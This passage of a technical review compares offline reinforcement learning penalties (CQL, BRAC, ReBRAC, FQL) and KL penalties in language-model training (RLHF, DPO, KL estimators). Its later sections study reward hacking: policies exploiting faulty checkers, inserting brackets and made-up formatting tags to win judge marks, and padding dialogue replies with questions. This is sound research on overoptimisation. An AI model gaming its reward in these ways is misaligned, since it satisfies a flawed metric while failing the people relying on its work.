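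Pessimism hurts performance when the data are adequate. In Liu's simulations at α = 8H, the unpenalised estimate lost less than either pessimistic version on tasks where the data covered the best policy's path well. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* reports experiments with no statistically significant difference between using the estimates directly and using more elaborate methods. Whether pessimism is ever necessary at large α is still an open question.

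## What the control benchmarks show

In the first large comparison, in 2020, Q-value penalties did much better than policy penalties. In later tests on the same simulated robots, most of the gap closed or reversed, largely because of changes to the networks and tuning. The strongest methods on newer tasks mostly constrain the policy, but few recent comparisons include a Q-value penalty like CQL's.

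### The scores that favoured CQL

Kumar and colleagues compared CQL with both forms of BRAC on D4RL. In the table, "medium" data come from a half-trained policy, while "random-expert" and "medium-expert" datasets each combine data from two policies. AntMaze has two datasets for each maze size, one of which is called "play" for the larger mazes. In Kitchen, a robot arm has to move several objects in turn.

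| Dataset | Cloning | BRAC, actor-only | BRAC, value penalty | CQL(H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, medium | 6.6 | 72.7 | 81.3 | 79.2 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 36.1 | 44.0 | 45.5 | 44.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 29.0 | 31.2 | 32.3 | 58.0 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 107.0 | 3.8 | −1.1 | 104.8 |
| HalfCheetah, random-expert | 1.3 | 30.2 | 2.2 | 92.5 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 111.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 111.0 |
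| AntMaze, medium maze (play) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 61.2 |
| AntMaze, large maze (play) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15.8 |
| Kitchen, partial | 33.8 | 0 | 0 | 49.8 |

The methods scored similarly on medium data for Walker2d and HalfCheetah, but very differently on most data that mixed policies. On all four datasets for the larger mazes, both forms of BRAC scored 0, while CQL scored between 14.9 and 61.2. A good route through these mazes has to combine parts of several mediocre trajectories.

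The KL penalty itself may not be the reason BRAC scored so poorly on expert data. BRAC scored 3.8 and −1.1 on the HalfCheetah expert data, while plain cloning scored 107.0. With a very large α, a KL penalty reduces to cloning, so it can score far higher than BRAC did. Either α was too small for those data, or the behaviour model was poor.

Kumar and colleagues took BRAC's locomotion scores from the paper that introduced D4RL, so they did not tune it alongside CQL. At least one of the rows for Walker2d's medium-expert and "mixed" data is probably a copying error, because each of the five baselines has the same score in both.

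### What re-tuning changed

CQL differed from its base algorithm, SAC, in more than the penalty. *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* lists the other changes: a different network architecture, a lower learning rate for the actor, an initial phase of pure imitation, no entropy term in the critic's targets, and a choice among several sampled actions at evaluation. Removing them greatly reduced performance on many D4RL tasks. Because the CQL paper mentions no separate validation tasks, *A Minimalist Approach* assumes that these details were tuned on D4RL.

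Kang and colleagues measured how much implementation details matter by re-implementing eight algorithms in one codebase. CRR, which applies its KL constraint through weighted cloning, rose from a total score of 525.2 to 702.3 on nine locomotion datasets, and CQL rose from 698.5 to 731.9. CQL's lead shrank from 173 points to 30, although neither method's way of staying near the data had changed.

An attempt to reproduce CQL's success in the mazes failed. On the medium maze with play data, the reproduction scored 0.3, compared with the published 61.2. Its total over six maze datasets was 89.0 instead of 303.6, despite using the official settings and searching over others. This weakens an important part of the evidence for CQL's advantage, though it doesn't prove that the original scores were wrong.

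Tarasov and colleagues re-tuned TD3+BC and IQL to compare them with ReBRAC, which penalises both the actor and the critic's targets, though the critic penalty matters less. They chose settings using four random seeds and tested them on ten others, which reduces the advantage of lucky runs. The table shows average scores.

| Method | Locomotion | AntMaze | Adroit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC, re-tuned | 70.3 | 28.7 | 49.9 |
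| IQL, re-tuned | 72.9 | 58.3 | 53.4 |
| CQL, copied from earlier papers | 73.6 | 50.6 | 40.3 |
| ReBRAC | 81.2 | 76.8 | 58.6 |

ReBRAC scored 84.0 on the medium maze with play data, where BRAC had scored 0. Both methods penalise distance from the data, so an actor penalty alone does not prevent success in long mazes. But CQL was now at a disadvantage because nobody had re-tuned it with ReBRAC's improvements, and its AntMaze average consists of the scores that Kang and colleagues could not reproduce.

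#### Depth, layer normalisation and discount

Some of those improvements matter more than the gap between the two families. BRAC and TD3+BC used networks with two hidden layers, while CQL and ReBRAC used three. Tarasov and colleagues think the extra layer may have caused the later gains.

Layer normalisation was essential to ReBRAC in the mazes. Tarasov and colleagues cite evidence that it prevents Q-values from growing catastrophically when the critic extrapolates. In Kang and colleagues' tests, removing it lowered CRR's score by 16.5% but had only a minor effect on CQL, plausibly because CQL already holds down extrapolated values. If so, comparisons without layer normalisation would favour the critic penalty, because an actor penalty lacks this safeguard.

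Tarasov and colleagues also found that ReBRAC needed the higher discount factor to achieve its maze scores. A reward 500 steps ahead keeps 61% of its value at γ = 0.999, compared with 0.7% at γ = 0.99.

### Whether the critic is the bottleneck

A policy can fail because its critic is wrong or because it makes poor use of a good critic. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, separated these causes with 15,488 training runs in eight environments. They first trained a critic by IQL, one-step learning or a contrastive method for goal-reaching tasks. They then extracted a policy from it in one of three ways:

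- weighted cloning, as in AWR
- direct maximisation of the Q-value with a cloning term, which is close to TD3+BC
- choosing the highest-valued of several actions sampled from a clone

The experiments varied the amount of data for the critic and for the policy separately. If extra data for the policy helps and extra data for the critic doesn't, the policy is the bottleneck.

The extraction method often mattered more than the critic. On a simulated walker with varied exploratory data, replacing weighted cloning with direct maximisation raised the score from 99 to 191 with the IQL critic. Then replacing the IQL critic with a one-step critic raised the score only to 193. Direct maximisation did at least about as well as weighted cloning in 15 of 16 combinations of task and critic.

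Part of the reason is that a few transitions can dominate training in weighted cloning when the weights are very unequal. An action with weight e¹⁰ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with weight e². In a test with little data, the policy overfitted these few transitions. Weighted cloning also stays within the range of the recorded actions, while direct maximisation can choose actions slightly outside it if the critic's estimates are higher there.

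These results conflict with the advice of Kang and colleagues, who recommended CRR and IQL because weighted cloning did well on both collections of data they tried. They compared whole algorithms, so differences between critics could hide a weakness in the extraction step. Park and colleagues held the critic fixed and tuned each extraction method separately, so their results are better evidence about extraction.

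The exception was the large AntMaze, where a one-step critic scored 0 with every extraction method and an IQL critic scored between 12 and 24. The harder part there was learning good values from mediocre trajectories with a distant reward. In the original comparison, BRAC scored 0 in mazes of this size while CQL made some progress, so this study gives little reason to dismiss work on the critic.

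Park and colleagues did not test a critic penalty either. None of their critics uses the trained policy's actions in its targets, so extrapolation error cannot build up through the targets, which is the problem CQL was designed to prevent. The study therefore shows that policy extraction is often the bottleneck once this build-up is prevented, but not how best to prevent it.

#### Unfamiliar states

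A further experiment suggests that both kinds of penalty may address the smaller problem. Park and colleagues continued training IQL policies online and measured how far the policies' actions were from an expert's. In many tasks, the error hardly changed at states in the dataset but fell at states the policy itself visited. The error at visited states was also the best predictor of performance. Actor and critic penalties are both applied at dataset states during offline training, and neither directly controls a network's output at states outside the dataset.

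Datasets with broader coverage helped, even when the recorded actions were noisier and worse. While the trained policy was running, nudging each action in the direction that raised its Q-value also helped. The second result is some evidence against a strict constraint, since the nudge moves the policy away from the actions it learned to prefer offline.

### Tuning by trial in the real environment

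Researchers usually choose an offline algorithm's settings by running many trained policies in the simulator. In *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) included this hidden testing in their measurements. For each of nine datasets, they trained 20 policies per algorithm with settings drawn at random from a fixed range. They then repeatedly took eight of the 20 and used a selection procedure that ran one episode at a time to find the best. An algorithm's score after N episodes is the true average return of the policy the procedure selects at that point.

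No algorithm did well everywhere. ReBRAC was the best for at least one testing budget on five datasets, and IQL was the best for at least one on four. Jackson and colleagues also built a program that combines the components of many earlier methods, but they left out CQL because they judged its performance did not justify its complexity.

More testing sometimes led to a worse choice. Some ReBRAC policies trained on Hopper's medium data had a lower average return than the best policies but occasionally scored higher in a single episode. With only one or two episodes per policy, the selection procedure tended to pick these erratic policies. A user who can run only a few trials on a real robot would face the same problem.

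Other reporting choices can also change a ranking. In Kang and colleagues' tests, TD3+BC totalled 737.8 on the locomotion datasets when they counted the best result during training, but 597.7 when they averaged results near the end. An offline user cannot identify the best point to stop training. *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* found large swings in performance near the end of training in every offline algorithm it examined, and trained policies often had some very poor episodes despite a good average.

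Jackson and colleagues also combined the two leading approaches by replacing ReBRAC's cloning term with IQL's weighted version. At every testing budget, the combination outperformed ReBRAC on six of the nine datasets and IQL on seven. In another experiment, they kept a learned model of the environment from an earlier method but trained the policy with ReBRAC instead of the CQL or critic ensembles used in existing model-based methods. The new version beat those methods on six datasets and tied with one of them on the other three. Each change also brought in other settings, so these results, though useful for engineering, don't isolate the effect of moving a penalty.

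### OGBench and the newer policies

By 2025, scores on many D4RL tasks had little room to improve, and researchers turned to OGBench, a harder set of locomotion and manipulation tasks. Its data often contain several distinct ways of acting in the same state, which a Gaussian policy represents poorly.

Park, Li and Levine (2025), in *Flow Q-Learning*, introduced an algorithm (FQL) that penalises only the actor. A flow model f first learns to turn random noise z into actions like those in the data. A second network, the actor, does the same in a single step and maximises

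E[ Q(s, π(s, z)) − α ‖π(s, z) − f(s, z)‖² ], with s from D and z from a standard normal distribution.

Both networks receive the same noise z, so each value of z has its own target action. In the earlier obstacle example, some values of z lead to a left turn and others to a right turn, so the penalty does not pull the actor towards the average of the two. The penalty's average over z is an upper bound on the squared Wasserstein distance between the two policies. This distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one policy into the other. The critic's targets contain no penalty.

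Instead of a penalty, value gradient flow (VGF) uses a limit on movement. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow*, sample N = 5 actions from a clone of the data and move each one L times:

a_i ← a_i + (ε/N) Σ k(a_j, a_i) ∇Q(s, a_j), summed over the N actions a_j.

Here ∇Q is the slope of the Q-value with respect to the action, and k is a similarity of at most 1 that gives nearby actions more influence. If the slope never exceeds c, no action can move further than εLc. The critic's targets average the Q-values of the moved actions, and the deployed policy takes the highest-valued one. A user can change L after training, and if L is zero, the policy chooses among the clone's own samples.

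The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this limit a "finite transport budget". It works like an actor constraint because it controls which actions the policy takes and which enter the targets, but it does not lower any Q-value. The limit is weak where the critic wrongly extrapolates a steep rise, because the formula then makes c large and the actions move further.

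The table gives success rates on OGBench, each averaged over five tasks. FBRAC is a variant of FQL that trains the flow model itself to maximise Q-values instead of training a separate one-step actor.

| Environment | IQL | ReBRAC | FBRAC | FQL | VGF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, large maze | 53 | 81 | 60 | 79 | not reported |
| Ant, giant maze | 4 | 26 | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 33 | 22 | 38 | 58 | 72 |
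| Ant soccer | 8 | 0 | 16 | 60 | 63 |
| One cube | 83 | 91 | 79 | 96 | 96 |
| Two cubes | 7 | 12 | 15 | 29 | 70 |
| 3×3 puzzle | 9 | 21 | 14 | 30 | 75 |
| 4×4 puzzle | 7 | 14 | 13 | 17 | 45 |

FQL made its largest gains over ReBRAC in ant soccer and the medium humanoid maze, and VGF made its largest gains over FQL on object-handling tasks. In the giant maze, neither matched ReBRAC, which uses a simpler Gaussian-style penalty. Xu and colleagues report baseline scores identical to those in *Flow Q-Learning*, so they probably copied the scores instead of re-running the methods. They also tuned the number of training steps L for each task, as Park and colleagues had tuned α for each environment.

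The comparison between FQL and similar methods is cleaner, because they share code and architecture and received similar tuning. Over all 50 OGBench tasks that use state measurements instead of images, FQL averages about 44, FBRAC 29 and a version with weighted cloning 16. All three constrain the actor to stay near the same data, so how an algorithm trains the actor can matter as much as whether it constrains the actor.

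#### Results from 2026

Several methods have since outperformed FQL. *Q-Flow* (2026) reports an average gain of 10.6 percentage points over FQL, including 31 points in the giant ant maze. Under a stronger training procedure, Q-Flow was 2.7 points ahead of QAM-E, the best competing method. Xu and colleagues describe QAM, on which QAM-E is based, as optimising a KL-regularised policy.

*Fast and Highly Expressive Policy Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a method with a one-step policy averages 68 on six OGBench tasks, compared with 47 for FQL. On two datasets for a simulated hand that manipulates a pen, the method averages 79, the highest score in the paper's comparison. Tarasov and colleagues had already reported higher scores for ReBRAC, with 103.5 on pen-human and 91.8 on pen-cloned. Differences in procedure may explain part of this gap, but a method's rank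 depends on which baselines its developers include and how they run them.

KL penalties remain competitive. Xia and Sun reached 69% on the two-cube tasks by applying a KL penalty to a flow's noise, and VGF reached 70%. The results come from separate papers, so the one-point difference doesn't show that VGF is better. Neither method needed to lower Q-values at unrecorded actions.

Work on the critic has also continued. Chen and Chen report that their method, which changes the critic's targets, outperformed strong baselines on D4RL's locomotion tasks, but those tasks are the least able to distinguish between modern methods. Neither *Flow Q-Learning* nor the VGF paper includes CQL in its offline OGBench comparison. The omission may reflect a belief that CQL is no longer competitive, but neither comparison tests this.

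### Separating the penalty from the rest of the algorithm

The scores show that an actor constraint can be enough for strong results on these tasks, including the long mazes that once seemed to require a critic penalty. FQL achieves such results with no penalty in the critic's targets, and ReBRAC loses little when its critic penalty is removed. However, the scores do not establish that penalising the actor is generally better than lowering Q-values, because none of these comparisons gives CQL the same networks, discount, policy class and testing budget as the other methods.

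Ensembles make the division between policy and value penalties even less clear, because they add some value pessimism to methods that explicitly penalize only the actor. In Kang and colleagues' tests, CRR's score fell by 20.8% without a second critic.

The best choice also depends on the data. Kang and colleagues tested six tasks from RL Unplugged, whose data record much of an agent's learning history and so cover many actions. Their tuned CQL totalled 2,077, CRR about 3,000, and SAC, which has no offline penalty, 3,090. But SAC failed almost completely on D4RL's locomotion data. Strong constraints work better than mild ones when the data cover few actions and worse when the data cover many, whether the algorithm constrains the policy or the Q-values.

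A more informative experiment would keep the policy side fixed and change only the critic. *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides a suitable design, in which a model trained only by cloning proposes a set of actions and a separately trained critic picks the one with the highest Q-value. Only the order of the Q-values affects this choice. Having a CQL critic and an unpenalised critic rank the same proposals would therefore show whether lowering Q-values improves their order. To compare that benefit with the benefit of an actor penalty, researchers would also have to vary how closely the next actions in the critic's targets follow the data.

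## KL penalties when the policy is a large language model

A language model produces one token (a word or part of one) at a time, so text generation fits the same framework as robot control. The state is the prompt x plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the environment only appends that token, which makes transitions deterministic. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) set the problem up this way in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*. The reward usually arrives once, at the end of the response, and is usually not discounted.

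The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of its token probabilities, so log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) is the sum of the token log-ratios. This sum can be computed exactly because both models output their token probabilities. Coverage is a bigger problem than in robotics because there are tens of thousands of possible tokens at each step, so a dataset rarely contains the same long response twice.

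### A dialogue model trained offline

*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques et al., 2019) applied offline Q-learning directly to text. People chatted online with more than 40 dialogue models, producing 14,232 pairs of user message and model reply. The researchers then computed rewards from the text for features such as positive sentiment, long conversations, laughter and asking questions.

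The critic started from the weights of the pretrained language model used as π_ref and gave a Q-value to each of 20,000 words. The behaviour policy was the mixture of all the models that had generated the chats, so it differed from π_ref. Jaques and colleagues argued that a model pretrained on far more text is a better guide to realistic language than one trained to imitate a small dataset.

Ninety crowd workers talked to the trained models and rated them on five seven-point scales. The table gives the average totals, out of 35, with margins of error between 1.5 and 2 points.

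| Method | Total rating |
|---|---|
| BCQ, adapted to words | 10.6 |
| Q-learning | 11.9 |
| Q-learning with pessimistic targets | 11.1 |
| KL penalty, ordinary Q-learning | 14.0 |
| KL penalty, soft Bellman equation | 14.7 |
| KL penalty, soft Bellman equation, averaged reference | 14.4 |

The pessimistic targets, which used the lowest of several estimates from a critic with randomly disabled units, did not improve the ratings by themselves. Without a KL penalty, Q-learning produced a model that earned reward by asking a question in every turn and filling each reply to the 30-token limit, mostly with implausible phrases. The replies of the KL-penalised models instead became more polite and cheerful.

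The KL-penalised models drew more of the rewarded reactions from users than the pretrained model did, but their quality ratings were no higher. The penalty therefore preserved the pretrained model's conversational quality.

### The penalty in RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces such hand-written rewards with a learned one. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a reward model R learns to predict their choices through

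P(y preferred to y′) = σ( R(x, y) − R(x, y′) ),

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). The language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a policy-gradient algorithm raises the probability of responses that score above a baseline. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common choice, samples several responses to each prompt and uses their average score as the baseline.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the usual way of adding the KL penalty. Every token t receives the reward

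−α log( π(y_t|x, y_<t)/π_ref(y_t|x, y_<t) ),

where y_<t is the response before that token, and the last token also receives R(x, y). Over the whole response, these rewards add up to R(x, y) − α log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ). Averaging over responses from π gives E[R] − α KL(π‖π_ref), with the KL taken between distributions over complete responses. This is a KL value penalty: an early token pays for the departures that follow it.

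The KL summed over tokens grows with response length. If a 200-token response has an average KL of 0.05 per token, the total is 10, and at α = 0.1 the penalty is 1.0. For a reward between 0 and 1, that penalty would cancel the largest possible gain.

The policy writes new responses in every round, so the algorithm can score complete responses and needs no bootstrapped estimates of their value. This removes the feedback loop that inflates Q-values offline. But the reward model is still trained on a fixed set of comparisons, usually between responses by the initial model. As the policy's writing changes, the reward model has to extrapolate, so the extrapolation error is now in the reward instead of the Q-value. The policy's new responses don't correct this error because nobody labels them. Comparisons of those responses would correct it, but collecting them costs money.

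### From the closed form to DPO

Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO, the method that χPO modifies, in 2023. It skips both the reward model and the sampling of new responses. With the reward in place of the Q-value, the earlier formula for the KL-optimal policy rearranges to

R(x, y) = α log( π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + α log Z(x).

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference between two rewards. Putting that difference into the formula for people's choices, and the trainable policy π in place of π*, gives the loss

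L(π) = −E[ log σ( α log( π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − α log( π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x) ) ) ],

where people preferred y⁺ to y⁻.

DPO is fully offline. Its loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios at recorded responses. If training halves the probability of both responses, the loss stays the same, and the lost probability goes to text that nobody compared.

#### Learning from another policy's responses

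The same equation helps with data from an outdated policy. Large training systems often generate text on separate machines that run an older checkpoint, so even nominally online training partly uses another policy's data. The standard correction multiplies each response's update by the response's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the older one. This ratio is a product over tokens and becomes extremely noisy. If the squared ratio for each token averages 1.01 and the tokens' ratios are independent, the squared ratio for a 1,000-token response averages about 21,000.

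A KL penalty can also keep the optimum unchanged, without an importance ratio. At the optimum, the penalised reward R(x, y) − α log( π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) equals α log Z(x) for every response. Subtracting the average penalised reward for a prompt from that of each response therefore gives zero, whichever policy generated the responses. Cao and colleagues prove that, within a broad class of updates, importance ratios and KL penalties are the only two ways to keep the optimum unchanged.

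Their guarantee for the KL version requires data that cover every policy the algorithm might choose. They also show that shifting the baseline by a constant acts as pessimism, so that the data need to cover only the policy to be matched. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) fits the equation by least squares and measures the KL from the exact checkpoint that generated each response, so the reference is the behaviour policy.

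### What the reference policy is for

A KL penalty limits extrapolation when it is measured from the source of the data. In RLHF, that source is whatever wrote the responses that people compared. If a developer trains a reward model on public comparisons of responses from other companies' models, a penalty for moving away from the developer's own initial model does not keep the policy near the reward model's training data.

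A reference policy can also serve as a prior for fluent text, as it did for Jaques and colleagues. It then need not have generated any of the data, but it must produce fluent text itself. If 40 dialogue models of uneven quality had generated the data, their average would represent the behaviour policy accurately but would be a poor guide to fluency.

The reference also has abilities that the reward doesn't test, and keeping the policy close to it reduces forgetting. In *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026) used a reference to give the policy skills it did not yet have. They trained a robot-control model built on a language model, penalised its forward KL from a frozen copy trained on demonstrations, and reduced the penalty coefficient to zero between steps 100,000 and 300,000.

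| Training | Familiar scenes | Unfamiliar scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 82% | 62% |
| Reinforcement learning, 1 million steps | 75% | 64% |
| The same, starting from the demonstration-trained weights | 87% | 69% |
| The same, with the temporary KL penalty | 93% | 77% |
| Reinforcement learning, 2 million steps | 92% | 77% |

The penalty roughly halved the training needed, and the final policy was much better than its reference. A penalty used to speed up training can be temporary, but one that guards against errors in a learned reward has to last as long as the policy keeps optimising that reward.

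In ordinary RLHF, a single fine-tuned model usually fills all these roles, which makes it hard to tell why a KL penalty helped.

### How far the optimum can move

For rewards between 0 and 1, the KL optimum can multiply a response's probability under the reference policy by at most e^(1/α), which is about 22,000 at α = 0.1. This bound motivated χPO. If a checker gives correct responses a reward of 1 and all others 0, and the reference policy is correct with probability p, the optimum is correct with probability p e^(1/α)/( p e^(1/α) + 1 − p ).

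| Success rate of the reference | Optimum at α = 1 | Optimum at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 99.96% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 99.6% |
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 69% |
| 0.0001% | 0.0003% | 2.2% |

The same figures apply if the "correct" responses are exploits that the checker wrongly accepts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that, with a faulty checker, the penalty limits how far the policy moves, but not in which direction. The penalty guarantees few exploits only if the reference rarely exploits the checker and the KL is small. If the reference exploits the checker once in a thousand responses, a KL of 0.5 limits the policy to exploiting it in about 13% of responses, but a KL of 5 allows about 80%.

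As α approaches zero, the optimum approaches the reference restricted to accepted responses. Many policies earn full reward, including one that always gives the same correct answer, and the KL term selects the one that keeps the reference's relative odds among correct answers. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this selection as the main function of KL in problems with binary rewards. So even a tiny α can affect the diversity of responses, although it hardly limits the reward.

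*Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) argues that the reverse KL confines a model to solutions its reference already supports, and proposes the forward KL instead. The reverse KL does limit the model, but only gradually, because a language model normally gives every token some probability. Rare solutions would be hard to learn even without the penalty, since a policy that learns from its own samples cannot reinforce a solution until it generates it. At a success rate of 0.0001%, that takes about a million attempts.

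### Estimating the gradient of the KL

Nobody can sum over all possible responses, so algorithms estimate the KL from sampled tokens. Let w be π_ref/π at the sampled token. The common estimates, which come from a blog post by John Schulman, are

k1 = −log w, k2 = ½ (log w)², k3 = w − 1 − log w.

The averages of k1 and k3 equal the true KL. k3 is popular because it is never negative and usually varies less than k1. k2 is biased but accurate when the two policies are close.

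A good estimate of the KL can still have the wrong gradient. Changing the policy changes both the log-ratio at each token and how often the policy samples that token, but automatic differentiation of a sampled estimate captures only the change in the log-ratio. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that the resulting gradient for k1 averages exactly zero, so putting k1 in the loss adds noise without constraining the policy. For k3, it gives the gradient of the forward KL. They found such losses in widely used open-source code and in the pseudocode for GRPO.

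The alternative is to treat the estimate as a constant and subtract it from the reward. The policy gradient then includes only the second effect, which is the full gradient for k1 but not for k3.

To see the size of the errors, suppose the policy picks token A 90% of the time and token B 10% of the time, while the reference picks each half the time. The KL is 0.368, and its gradient with respect to the policy's log-odds for A is 0.198. A positive gradient means the penalty pushes the policy back towards the reference. The last column shows what happened when Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics (*A Comedy of Estimators*, 2025).

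| Estimate and place | Average gradient in the example | Training in Shah and colleagues' runs |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | 0.198 | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | Often unstable |
| k3 in the reward | −0.202 | Partial or complete collapse |
| k3 in the loss | 0.400 | Stable |

With k3 in the reward, the penalty in this example pushes the policy away from the reference. In general, the penalty's gradient is the gradient of the reverse KL minus the gradient of the forward KL, and here the forward KL's gradient is larger. This gives a simple explanation for the collapse, which Shah and colleagues attribute to high bias and variance.

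k3 in the loss is stable because the forward KL also pulls the policy towards the reference. But it leads to a different optimum. For a single decision, Tang and Munos give it as

π(y) = α π_ref(y)/( λ − r(y) ),

where r is the reward and the constant λ makes the probabilities sum to one. At α = 0.1, this policy is correct about 90% of the time in every row of the earlier table, including the last, where the reverse KL allows 2.2%. The forward KL charges for neglecting what the reference does often, so the rarity of a new response adds almost nothing to the cost. It therefore gives little protection against a rare exploit if the policy ever finds it. Across long responses, k3 in the loss does not follow the gradient of any divergence between whole responses, so this formula is only a guide.

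Putting k3 in the loss worked about as well as using a correct gradient while the policy stayed close to its reference. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with α = 0.001, the two methods gave similar reward at each level of KL. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model that was far from it at the start. The correct gradient steadily reduced the KL, while k3 in the loss reduced it only slightly.

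For a single token, k2 in the loss has the correct gradient, so *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* combines the value of k3 with the gradient of k2. This gradient is also biased when an older policy generated the text. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) reduces noise by replacing the sampled token's log-ratio with the exact KL over the vocabulary at each position. Storing the probabilities of 130,000 to 260,000 tokens takes a lot of memory, so Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, compute the exact sum for the 32 most likely tokens and sample one token from the rest.

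### In the reward or in the loss

Even with correct gradients, putting the KL penalty in the reward is different from putting it in the loss. A penalty in the reward affects a token's update through the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end of the response, whereas a penalty in the loss affects it only through the divergence at that token. This is the same choice as the earlier one between a KL value penalty and an actor-only penalty.

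Shah and colleagues favour putting the KL penalty in the reward. At α = 0.05, k1 in the reward outperformed k3 in the loss with both of their models. The relative gain for the Qwen model was 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training domain. For the Llama model, it was 16% on mathematics and 4% on science. Part of the gain may come from a weaker penalty, because the two placements restrain the policy by different amounts at the same α, and smaller coefficients worked better for both placements.

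Zhang and Ba reach the opposite conclusion. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine. WARP, which puts the KL in the reward, averaged 10.6% over seven datasets, compared with 31.2% for GRPO with k3 in the loss. They argue that penalizing each token for the KL of later tokens does not help when reasoning is long and the reward is reliable. But WARP is a complete algorithm by other researchers, so the placement of the KL may not explain the whole gap.

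Response length could explain why these results differ. Shah and colleagues capped responses at 1,024 tokens in their main experiments, and the sum of later log-ratios becomes noisier as responses get longer. A direct test would vary response length and tune α separately for each placement.

Zhang and Ba's results also suggest that the reverse KL is not always the right target. With the 32-token estimate, the forward KL averaged 42.3% and the reverse KL 36.4%. The reverse KL reached 42.5% when they added a term that moves probability away from the most likely tokens. The forward KL seems to have done better without that term because it kept the policy varied.

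### Overoptimisation since 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton published the standard account of reward overoptimisation in 2022. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its judgements. As a policy optimised a small model's reward, the gold score first rose and then fell, roughly following

d ( a − b log d ), with d = √KL(π‖π_ref).

The constants a and b depended on the size of the reward model. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given KL, so it acted much like early stopping.

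*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) used the same design with newer models. The task was to summarise forum posts. The table shows how often the gold model preferred a trained model's summary to the human-written one. For the results in the last column, the algorithm periodically replaced the reference policy with the current policy.

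| Model | Before | DPO | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO, reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion | 17.8% | 45.9% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 25.6% | 68.0% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen, 0.5 billion | 16.4% | 48.5% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.1% | 71.6% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For the smaller Pythia model, no fixed KL coefficient matched the gold score achieved with resets. This differs from the exact case, where, as shown earlier, repeated updates are equivalent to one with a smaller α, so a weaker fixed penalty should do as well as resets. The path that training takes evidently matters as well as how far the policy moves, so KL alone does not determine how much overoptimisation occurs.

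Ackermann and colleagues suggest that exploits tend to be narrow peaks in the learned reward. During each round, the reward's gradient shrank after the reward levelled off, as did the reward model's errors on the current responses. They therefore penalised the squared size of the gradient directly, with no KL term. The next table compares the results on following instructions (how often a judge preferred the response to a reference answer) and on school mathematics (accuracy).

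| Task, source of reward and model size | Before | No penalty | KL | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, reward model, 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Instructions, reward model, 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Mathematics, exact check, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Mathematics, exact check, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
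| Mathematics, model as judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Mathematics, model as judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The KL penalty helped when another model supplied the reward, but had no effect or hurt when a program checked the answer. In the last row, the policy trained without a penalty ended far below its starting accuracy, even though the judge had access to the correct answer. In the judge experiments, unpenalised policies learned to write extra brackets and made-up formatting tags that earned high marks. These results come from small models, and the gradient penalty could fail where a reward is wrong over a broad, flat region.

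### Why reasoning runs drop, shrink or reset the penalty

In many reasoning runs, a program computes the reward by checking the final answer or running software tests. This removes the strongest reason for staying near the source of the data, because there is no reward model that has to extrapolate. A useful chain of reasoning may also look very different from the initial model's writing, and dropping the penalty saves the memory needed for a second model. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) is one of several recent methods that set α to zero, and Ackermann and colleagues report that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo also left the penalty out. Kimi's developers kept it for stability.

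Training against an exact check can still go wrong. Ackermann and colleagues' unpenalised run on harder competition mathematics kept improving on the easiest questions after step 250, but its accuracy on the hardest fell from 15.2% to 14.3% by step 1,000.

Training on old data is another reason to keep a small penalty. When Shah and colleagues trained on responses from checkpoints up to 20 updates old, some runs with no KL term became unstable, and an α of 0.005 stabilised them. Zhang and Ba also needed a small positive α to prevent collapse when they trained all of a model's weights.

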